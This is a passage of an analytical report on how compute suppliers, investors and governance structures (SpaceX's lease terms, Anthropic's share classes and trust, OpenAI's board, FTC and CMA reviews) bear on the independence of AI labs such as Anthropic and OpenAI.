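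The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued on a podcast in November that if data-centre space became scarcer, SpaceX could use the clause to give notice and then offer Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. Musk replied that the clause works in both directions, because SpaceX would earn less if computing became plentiful and cheap. IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reports both remarks.

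Doubling the rent would cost Anthropic another $37 billion a year. The existing rent already equals more than half of the company's revenue, which averaged about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic has enough cash to pay a higher price for a while, and its revenue is growing, but 90 days is far too short to build a replacement. Its best protection is to arrange other capacity before the fixed periods end.

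In November a report suggested that Anthropic might stop renting computing capacity from SpaceX after the middle of 2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). Less than two weeks later he said that Anthropic could seek another ten gigawatts, IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reported. SpaceX had only about 1.7 gigawatts in operation at the end of September. Musk has an interest in making demand look strong, so his remark is weak evidence of Anthropic's plans.

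### Could SpaceX withdraw capacity over Anthropic's conduct?

In May, Musk wrote on X that he was content to lease Colossus 1 to Anthropic after spending time with its senior staff, whose efforts to make Claude good for humanity had impressed him. He added that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison, who quotes the posts, assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called the arrangement a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

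The condition was not in the press release, and Euronews (2026) noted that nobody had confirmed whether it was in the contract. Musk softened his position in July, after an X user suggested that he could "kill" Anthropic if he wanted to (Washington Examiner, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, 2026). He called the lab the leader in AI and promised never to "cut them off in a way that hurt them badly" (Miami Herald). He made that promise in a post on X, which is not binding, and he could change his mind again.

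The terms disclosed in October make SpaceX's claimed right to withdraw over Anthropic's conduct less important. Anthropic's filing describes the first months of each agreement as non-cancelable, which is hard to reconcile with such a broad right, although the contract may contain exceptions for a serious breach. After those months, either side can end the agreement by giving notice, without a reason, so SpaceX could act on any objection to Anthropic's behaviour without having to prove harm. There is no public record that it has tried.

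Musk's talks with Anthropic staff before the lease were at least a crude check on the lab's conduct, but a poor substitute for an independent one. He runs a competing developer, he published no standard, and he could use the same threat to get a higher price.

### Does a supplier's money keep a lab quiet?

Export controls on AI chips are a good test of a supplier's influence on a lab. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, but Anthropic has long argued that the United States should restrict such sales, partly to keep authoritarian governments from leading in AI.

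Anthropic supported export controls on chips well before Nvidia invested in it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the controls in an essay in January 2025. In April the company asked the government to enforce them more strictly and described smugglers hiding chips in fake pregnancy bumps and beside live lobsters. Nvidia publicly dismissed these stories as "tall tales".

Nvidia announced its investment in Anthropic that November. Two months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei attacked a policy Nvidia had lobbied for when he compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia still bought more Anthropic stock at the public offering.

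This is fairly strong evidence that Nvidia's money did not silence Anthropic on the issue, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would be equally independent on others. The lab had held its view in public for years, so a sudden silence would have been embarrassing, and the controls also hold back its Chinese competitors. Criticising a supplier's sales policy is also a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have campaigned even harder without the investment.

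SpaceX's lease to Anthropic seems to have changed Musk's tone more than the lab's. He was calling Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic" in February 2026, three months before the lease and four months before SpaceX went public with Anthropic as an important customer. He may have softened because he was sincerely impressed by what he saw, but he also had a financial reason to, since the lease was worth billions of dollars in rent.

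### Circular financing

Critics call these arrangements circular because money can pass from a supplier to a lab and back as payment for chips. This makes sales weaker evidence of demand, as with Amazon's cloud revenue from Anthropic. It also concentrates risk, because if a lab ran short of money, the same company would suffer as its supplier, lender and investor. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co. told Reuters that the financing was "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support it.

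Financial authorities have worried mainly about debt. In its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England warned that AI companies were becoming more closely tied to credit markets and to one another, so a fall in asset prices could cause loan losses that threaten the wider financial system. Its concern was financial stability rather than suppliers' control over labs, but the two are related because a lender or supplier that cannot afford a lab's failure has a reason to press the lab for revenue when trouble starts.

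The money Anthropic's suppliers have paid or could still provide equals about a tenth of the roughly $900 billion it has committed to spend, nearly all of it on computing. The seven suppliers paid $26.0 billion in November, and Broadcom, Amazon, Google and AMD could still provide up to $69.5 billion between them. Most of the rest will have to come from customers. The suppliers can therefore help Anthropic through a bad year, but they could not support it for long if its sales stopped growing, and they have good reason to want that growth.

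### Cloud investors in China

Chinese cloud companies finance labs in a similar way, sometimes with much larger stakes. Alibaba, which develops its own Qwen models, disclosed that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, in the year to March 2024. Part of the investment was reportedly in credits for Alibaba's cloud. The stake was more than twice the size of Amazon's in Anthropic after the public offering, and Moonshot was a far smaller company with less money of its own. American export controls also limit how many advanced chips a Chinese lab can get elsewhere, so Moonshot probably had worse alternatives to Alibaba than Anthropic has to Amazon. The size of the stake does not show that Alibaba directed Moonshot's decisions, and other investors have since bought shares in the lab.

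## What votes, board seats and information do partners and investors hold?

A shareholder's powers depend on the rights attached to its shares and any others it has negotiated. These rights range from a say in who runs the company to access to its accounts. Amazon owns about 14.5% of Anthropic but elects none of its directors, while the OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI and elects all of its directors.

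### The ladder of rights

Holders of voting shares help elect directors and vote on the few questions that the law or the company's charter puts to shareholders, such as a merger. They don't normally vote on when to release a model. A minority holder's vote also has little effect when someone else holds more than half the votes.

A board seat gives more power. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve large contracts and read the board's papers, which at an AI lab may include safety test results. But a director of a Delaware company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, owes loyalty to that company and not to the investor that nominated them. An Amazon executive on Anthropic's board could not properly support a contract to benefit Amazon or pass Anthropic's plans to Amazon's own AI teams, whereas Amazon can openly pursue its own interests when it negotiates as a supplier.

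A board observer may attend meetings and read board papers but cannot vote. Observers usually don't owe the company a director's duties, so companies bind them with confidentiality agreements and may ask them to leave when the board discusses the investor or partner they work for. An observer may still hear about a decision early enough for their employer to object.

Consent rights are vetoes over named decisions. Microsoft's 2019 contract with OpenAI included them, which gave Microsoft great bargaining power once OpenAI needed to change its structure. A veto lets its holder block a change but not force one, so a veto over mergers would not help a partner that wanted a model released sooner.

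Information rights let an investor see accounts, budgets or forecasts. Delaware law also lets any stockholder, even one without a vote, inspect certain company records for a proper purpose. A cloud provider learns through its business with a lab how much capacity the lab has ordered and for when. The US Federal Trade Commission has studied what else such partners can see.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

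Anthropic separated voting rights from financial rights more thoroughly than most companies do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of common stock, three of which carry no claim on profits.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Lichtenberg |
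| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires | Anthropic |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote | Anthropic |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors | Anthropic |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only | Anthropic |

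Amazon holds Class N stock, as do Google and the six other companies that bought shares privately alongside the public offering. If one of them sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the stock generally converts into Class A and gains a vote. The buyer would still have little voting power. Even if all of Anthropic's ordinary stock were Class A, a 14.5% holding would carry only about 7% of the general vote, because Class A holders together have 49.9% of it.

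The exception "where the law requires" gives Class N holders some protection, because Delaware law lets the holders of a class vote separately on a charter amendment that would adversely change the rights of their shares. Amazon and Google probably have the two largest blocks of Class N, so they could have real power over such an amendment. This could help them defend the value of their stock, but it gives them no say over release dates or safety tests.

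All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% of their shares and keep the controlling vote. They also vote their own Class A shares. Two agreements that Rijo found among the filing's exhibits let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote shares belonging to two charities.

If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. The share disappears once the founders' company has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Class A investors would then decide general votes, though Amazon and Google still would not unless Anthropic changed the terms of their stock.

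The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' voting control before the offering. Shareholders may have valued the founders' leadership more than a vote, or thought that refusing might delay a very profitable sale.

### Who elects the seven directors

Before the offering, three groups elected Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) infers who elected each director from the company's charter and announcements. Common shareholders elected Dario Amodei and the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Holders of voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi, of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The trust elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and had a fourth seat to fill.

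The offering removed the investors' separate seat. The general vote now elects three directors, so the founders can choose all three with the Class F share alone. The trust elects the other four, although Zinner notes that one of those appointments needs additional approval. The non-voting preferred stock that Amazon and Google bought in 2026 gave them no vote for the old investors' seat. Court documents made public in 2025 showed that Google had no vote, director or board observer at Anthropic.

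The trust's board majority is recent, and one vacancy can end it. According to the business ethics professor Kingston, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Narasimhan's appointment had given the trust's directors a majority. Another director, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. During those five months, he could therefore have prevailed over all three trust directors if the other two directors chosen by shareholders had sided with him.

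Four directors can replace a chief executive who insists on releasing a dangerous model, but the trustees themselves cannot order a delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic told investors the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. Both descriptions can be true if the trust acts through the directors it elects.

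It is also unclear which decisions management must bring to those directors. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

The trust also has information rights. The pre-offering charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The trust's directors could then try to stop a partner from acquiring either.

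Partners have no formal role in choosing the trustees. The trustees appoint their successors by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, so the trust may be more independent of Amazon than of the people it oversees.

### How founders and employees can override the trust

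For years, the main doubt about the trust was whether investors could abolish it. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, warned that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or end it, and complained that Anthropic had not published the details. In June, Fortune (2026) reported a law paper's conclusion that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. loops found no such power in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. Anthropic published that agreement in October, as an exhibit to its filing.

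The offering gave insiders the leading role. Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The founders' 50.1% is not enough alone, because the Class F share has no vote on the trust's four directors. Employees' Class E stock lets them vote on specified protections. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had earlier described this stock as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Employees lose the stock if they go to work for a rival.

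So a partner that wanted to remove the trust would have to persuade the founders and a large part of the staff. That protects the trust from Amazon or Google much better than a rule that let investors remove it alone, but it protects less well against commercial pressure in general. Class E stock pays nothing, but many employees also own shares or options that do. If a long pause in releases halved the share price, the people who could vote to override the trust would be among those losing money.

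### What investors kept by contract

Anthropic also published its investors' rights agreement. In American venture capital, such an agreement usually gives large investors regular financial statements and budgets, a chance to buy into later funding rounds, and help selling their shares once the company is public. The rights to financial information and to join later rounds normally end when the company goes public. Every investor then receives quarterly reports, and US rules restrict what a listed company can tell selected shareholders in private.

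Anthropic's investors once had a stronger right over some board decisions. An earlier charter referred to a confidential list of matters that needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the investors' director. On a board of seven, 61% means five votes, so the trust's four directors could not have approved those matters alone. By autumn 2026 the charter no longer contained this rule. The investors' director could still trigger protections against dilution by refusing to approve certain new issues of stock. loops suspected that the investors' rights agreement gave that director further powers.

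Amazon, Google and Broadcom's remaining influence comes mostly from their supply and financing contracts, none of which depends on a board seat.

### Who controls OpenAI's board

OpenAI's formal structure is simpler. A memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 confirms that the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. It also gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee authority to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The memorandum is much stronger evidence than a company announcement because it is public and was agreed with a law enforcement official.

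Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive or a designated alternative normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee's power is therefore to intervene in a decision that starts with management.

Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, so the same people often supervise and run the business. Two directors are exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer, a role that can serve the Foundation as well as an investor.

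The OpenAI Foundation has the power to choose every director, so Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, about 27% in October 2025 and 25% by the middle of 2026, doesn't let it choose any. Nor do SoftBank's 13%, Amazon's 5% or Nvidia's smaller stake. The companies' announcements mention no board observers for these partners. But OpenAI has not published its shareholder agreements, so outsiders cannot rule out vetoes or special information rights. They also don't know whether Microsoft kept any of its 2019 veto when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation.

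SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, became chairman of Stargate, the data-centre venture SoftBank announced with OpenAI in January 2025. That gives SoftBank influence over some of the sites OpenAI will depend on, though not over OpenAI's board.

Large shareholders also have an unusual right to sue. In a private Delaware public benefit corporation, shareholders who together own at least 2% can do so if they believe the directors have failed to balance profit with the company's public purpose. Microsoft, SoftBank and Amazon each own enough of OpenAI to sue. They could in principle argue that the directors had given too little weight to safety or to shareholders' returns.

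### November 2023: influence without a seat

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and Microsoft had no seat, observer or vote on it. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chair of the board, and he resigned the same day.

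Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI $13 billion, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, responded that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership.

Over the weekend, investors including the venture firms Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures pressed for Altman's return. Thrive had been preparing to buy shares from employees at a valuation of about $86 billion, so the staff also stood to lose money if OpenAI collapsed. Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The directors looked for alternatives to reinstating him, and Sutskever later testified that they had discussed a merger with Anthropic. That night they refused to reinstate Altman and named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.

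Within hours, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. By Monday, most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. More than 700 eventually signed. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

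Nadella said in interviews that OpenAI's governance had to change, whether or not Altman returned. He also played down Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI, telling the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft had the people, computing power and rights to carry on if the lab disappeared.

On the night of Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair a new board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board. As concessions to the old directors, Altman accepted an independent investigation and did not regain his board seat until the following March. According to Stokel-Walker, the investigation later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety.

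### Microsoft or the employees?

The order of events suggests that the employees mattered most. Investors pressed the board all weekend, but it still chose Shear. It gave in only after nearly everyone who could build OpenAI's models had threatened to leave. Microsoft's plan to hire Altman and Brockman would have hurt OpenAI, but a company can survive the loss of two executives far more easily than the loss of its staff. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way, so the directors probably had no plan for a mass threat to quit.

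But the employees' threat to leave depended heavily on Microsoft. People with large unsold shareholdings and no other job lined up might have signed an angry letter and stayed. Microsoft offered them a way to keep working together, with Altman and the computing power they needed, and it already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. This gave them an excellent outside option, as in the earlier bargaining example. Some would have followed Altman to a start-up, but a start-up could not have supplied that much computing power within a week.

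Microsoft's executives also gave their opinions on possible new directors, according to messages from the Musk lawsuit that GeekWire reviewed. They had no shareholder right to do so, but they could comment because Altman and the others negotiating his return needed Microsoft's support. But commenting on candidates gave them less influence than choosing directors would have, and none of the three directors on the new board worked for Microsoft.

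Microsoft may not have wanted OpenAI's staff to accept its offer. Hiring them would have been expensive and would have damaged its investment, which was worth far more with OpenAI intact. The offer was most useful as a threat it never had to carry out. To test that threat, the old board would have had to risk the collapse of the organisation it was supposed to protect.

The episode is good evidence that a partner without formal rights can help reverse a mission body's decision, but not that it could do so alone or that staff would support it in a dispute about safety. Many of OpenAI's researchers might have sided with the directors if they had believed that Altman was about to release a dangerous system.

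### Why Microsoft gained an observer seat and gave it up

When Altman formally resumed his post on 29 November, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Dee Templeton, a Microsoft vice-president, took the role. An observer could not have prevented another dismissal, but would probably have given Microsoft more than a few minutes' warning.

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, after about seven months. It told OpenAI that the new board had made significant progress and that an observer was no longer necessary. Competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union were examining the partnership at the time, which gave Microsoft another reason to leave. Apple had been expected to take a similar seat, according to press reports, but did not. OpenAI said it would instead hold regular meetings with its main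 partners and investors, so Microsoft lost access to the board's discussions but still had a way to get information from the company.

The legal difficulty comes from Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 US law that bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies above a certain size. Someone who knows both companies' prices and product plans could help them avoid competing, even without an explicit agreement. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI until March 2023, and Musk's lawsuit challenged that overlap as well as Templeton's role.

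Section 8's ban on shared directors and officers does not mention observers. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department told the court in Musk's case that a company should not be able to avoid the ban by sending an observer. The concern is reasonable, because an observer reads much the same papers as a director and usually owes the company fewer duties. It grows as partners become rivals. Microsoft listed OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report three weeks after giving up its observer seat.

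## Have competition authorities found that partners control the labs?

American and British reviews in 2024 and 2025 did not find that any partner controlled OpenAI or Anthropic. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) came closest when it found that Microsoft had "material influence" over OpenAI, which is a weaker power than control under British law. Competition authorities can make companies hand over contracts, emails and strategy papers, so their reviews draw on evidence that outsiders rarely see. The published versions leave out much of this evidence, and the authorities were looking for harm to competition, not harm to safety.

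### The Federal Trade Commission's study

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to produce documents about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. It relied on Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it question companies to learn how a market works, even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. The orders covered the agreements, senior managers' analyses, and each partner's influence over decisions such as when to launch a product and whom to hire. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), an FTC staff report, presents the main findings and takes no position on whether anyone acted illegally.

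The cloud companies had significant equity in the labs and some rights to a share of their revenue. At least some of the five companies recognised that a cloud company might eventually buy its lab outright, though others were less keen. One cloud company had claimed publicly that separate teams handled its investment and its cloud contract. But internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one cloud company listed the lab's large spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

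According to another internal document, the cloud company expected that if a lab ran out of money, it could recover its costs by reselling the hardware's capacity or using it itself. This would have made a threat to withdraw the company's chips more credible.

The FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. But they also found that the companies used such rights to different extents, and that some had more potential than others to affect a lab's daily work.

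Some contracts restricted what a lab could offer elsewhere. At least one barred the lab from releasing a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. Such a term could hinder a cautious release that starts with the lab's own customers, whose use the lab can watch most closely, though the lab could still hold the model back from everyone.

Depending on the partnership, the cloud companies could also see the labs' revenue figures, customer numbers, training methods and models. One cloud company received revenue trends every week, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Some partners exchanged engineers, whom one company called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Another described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. What a cloud company learns could help it replace its lab's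 models and depend less on the lab.

To protect confidential information, the staff often wrote only that "at least one" partnership had a given term. Readers therefore can't tell whether any of the most restrictive terms applied to Anthropic or all of them came from Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. The documents also date from before September 2024, and both labs have signed very different contracts since then.

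### The partial dissent

The FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 to publish the report, but two of them, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, objected to its fifth section, where the staff discussed how the partnerships might harm competition. Labs might find it too expensive to change clouds, for example, and start-ups might struggle to get computing power. The staff had some evidence for both concerns. OpenAI still seemed to be moving its software to Azure 17 months after it announced the switch, and one cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods.

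Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the partnerships themselves. He wrote that readers should skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". His objection to the predictions is reasonable, and the staff wrote that the effect on competition was beyond the scope of their work. The objection weakens the findings about contract terms much less, and Ferguson considered those findings valuable. He also wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies did not control AI developers to weaken a competitive threat.

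Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, suggested also studying whether contracts between these companies contain design requirements that change what consumers see. Her concern was free speech, but such requirements could also strengthen or weaken a model's safeguards, so her question is closer to safety than most of the staff's questions.

### How the British test works

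The CMA can review a partnership as a merger only if one company has gained enough control over the other. The target's UK turnover must also exceed a threshold (£70 million when the CMA considered Anthropic), or the two companies must together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA's deadline is normally four months after the deal or after the important facts come to light, whichever is later.

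British law recognises three levels of control. The lowest, material influence, is the ability to significantly affect a company's policy, meaning how it behaves in the marketplace, including its strategy and commercial goals. The next, de facto control, is the ability to determine that policy. The highest is a controlling interest, such as a majority of the votes. *Open and shut*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, explains that an investor that moves up a level can trigger a review even if it has held shares for years.

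The CMA applied this test in three decisions: *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) and *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

| Partnership | Date of decision | Material influence? | De facto control? | Why the CMA went no further | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Not decided | Not decided | UK turnover and market share too small | CMA |
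| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No | No | Google had not reached the lowest level of control | CMA |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Yes, since 2019 | No | Microsoft had not moved up a level | CMA |

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

The CMA ended the Amazon case on size alone, so its decision isn't evidence for or against Amazon's influence over Anthropic. Amazon maintained that it had not gained material influence, but it had the right to advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Amazon also had a right to hear first about any potential change of control over Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer. This right did not let Amazon block a sale, but it might have discouraged other bidders, because Amazon could then beat their offers.

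Anthropic has almost certainly outgrown the £70 million threshold since then. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, so even 1% of that from British customers would be about $170 million in three months. But the CMA could review the partnership again only if Amazon's level of control had recently changed.

The Google decision is more informative. Google had no votes in Anthropic and no right to a board seat. It could consult Anthropic's management, but other investors had the same or similar rights and might have wanted different things. Anthropic also had more than one source of computing power, funding and distribution.

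The CMA did not consider these facts sufficient, since even a supplier without exclusive rights can have material influence. It also read the companies' internal documents, which showed frequent but mostly technical contact. It found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy. These findings are fairly good evidence that Google did not interfere in Anthropic's business decisions up to 2024, because they cover how the companies behaved as well as what their contracts allowed.

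The FTC report listed Google's publicly reported investment in Anthropic as $2.55 billion, about a ninth of what Google had invested just before the 2026 public offering.

### Why Microsoft had influence but not control

The CMA began looking at Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, shortly after Sam Altman's dismissal and return. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. OpenAI at first denied even this. It later told the CMA about Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position, but the published decision blacks out most of the details.

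Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI too long ago for the CMA to review it. The CMA saw no reason to investigate in 2019 because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in the UK, and by 2023 the deadline had passed. The CMA could therefore act only if Microsoft's influence had since increased to de facto control.

The CMA found a good deal of evidence of influence. Microsoft's control of computing power had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about a planned collaboration with a firm whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The 2019 and 2021 agreements also gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit board, but Microsoft never used this right and the 2023 agreements left it out.

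But OpenAI also did things that did not suit Microsoft, such as finding new investors, pursuing deals with other companies and arranging computing power from other suppliers. A partner that can talk a lab out of one such deal has material influence, while a partner with de facto control could decide the lab's policy on all of them. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree" of material influence but could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy. It acknowledged that no clear line separates the two levels.

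The CMA also studied internal documents about Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, and judged Microsoft to be "an influential actor, rather than a driver". Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors who dismissed Altman, and it commented on the new board only through him. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but the CMA considered OpenAI's executives and staff important to the outcome too. This supports the view that neither Microsoft's offer of jobs nor the employees' threat to leave would have been as effective alone.

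The CMA's decision depended partly on its timing. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up some of its exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's computing, and the CMA cited OpenAI's reduced dependence on Microsoft as a reason for its finding. If the CMA had decided a year earlier, it might have found de facto control.

The CMA opened its formal inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced its decision the next day. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suspected government pressure to support economic growth had affected the result. The inquiry's short length is weak evidence for this, because the CMA had already been collecting documents for about 15 months. ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reports a warning about the decision from Joel Bamford, the CMA official who signed it. He said it concerned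 only jurisdiction and did not rule out competition concerns about the partnership.

### Could the US have made Google sell its stake in Anthropic?

In August 2024 an American court ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in internet search and search advertising. That November the Justice Department and a group of states proposed remedies, one of which would have made Google sell its investments in AI companies that might compete with its search engine, including its stake in Anthropic.

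Anthropic opposed a forced sale of Google's stake, telling the court in February 2025 that losing the investment would give OpenAI and Microsoft an advantage, according to a Reuters story by Godoy. Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025) quotes a filing from the same month, apparently Anthropic's, which argued that the sale would lower the company's market value and make it harder to develop new products.

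The government dropped the proposal in March. The Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) explained that banning such investments could have "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The government was still worried that Google could use its capital to influence AI companies, so it asked the court to make Google give notice of future investments. Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan* (2025) reported that Google could keep the stakes it already had.

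Anthropic's opposition reveals little about whether Google influenced it, since an entirely independent company would also fight to keep a large investor.

The court issued its final judgment in December 2025. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that the court refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. It also explains that the court extended some remedies to generative AI so that Google could not use its dominance in search to gain an advantage there. The remedies last six years, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. The case was about Google's conduct in search, and Google was free to buy more Anthropic stock in 2026.

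### Other reviews and newer British rules

In January 2024, the European Commission announced that it was checking whether EU merger rules covered Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. The following month, the French competition authority opened an inquiry into generative AI that included Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic.

Britain has since given Google and Apple "strategic market status", which means they must report certain deals above fairly low UK thresholds before completing them, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Competition Update*. If Google wanted a much larger stake in a lab, the CMA might learn of the deal in advance, instead of trying to establish jurisdiction years later as it did with Microsoft.

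### What competition reviews can miss

If Microsoft persuaded OpenAI to cut two weeks of testing to release a new model sooner, rival developers would face stronger competition and customers would have another product to choose from. A competition authority would therefore have little reason to object, even if the shorter testing made the model more dangerous. It would be far more likely to act if Microsoft kept a thoroughly tested model off rival clouds.

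The finding of material influence still matters for safety because release dates are both commercial and safety decisions. A partner that can affect a lab's commercial policy can probably affect its release dates too. In its orders, the FTC asked about partners' influence over product launches. But neither the FTC nor the CMA identified a release that a partner hurried or delayed in its published findings, and because some passages are redacted, readers cannot tell whether the authorities saw such a case.

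The CMA's decision on Microsoft mentions safety work only briefly, when it records OpenAI's statement that OpenAI alone decides how to divide its resources between research, safety and commercial products. OpenAI made this statement while also denying that Microsoft had material influence over it. The CMA saw evidence that OpenAI developed its models independently, but it did not report checking the claim about safety.

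## How do long-term compute commitments constrain a lab's decisions?

A lab that has promised to pay for years of computing can come under pressure even if no partner demands anything, because the payments fall due whether or not it releases a model. Anthropic's purchase and lease agreements total $900.9 billion and run until 2045. OpenAI's known contracts have a face value of about $730 billion. Whether such commitments make it harder to delay a release for safety reasons depends on how much the lab is obliged to pay and how much cash it has when the payments are due.

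### Why labs order capacity years ahead

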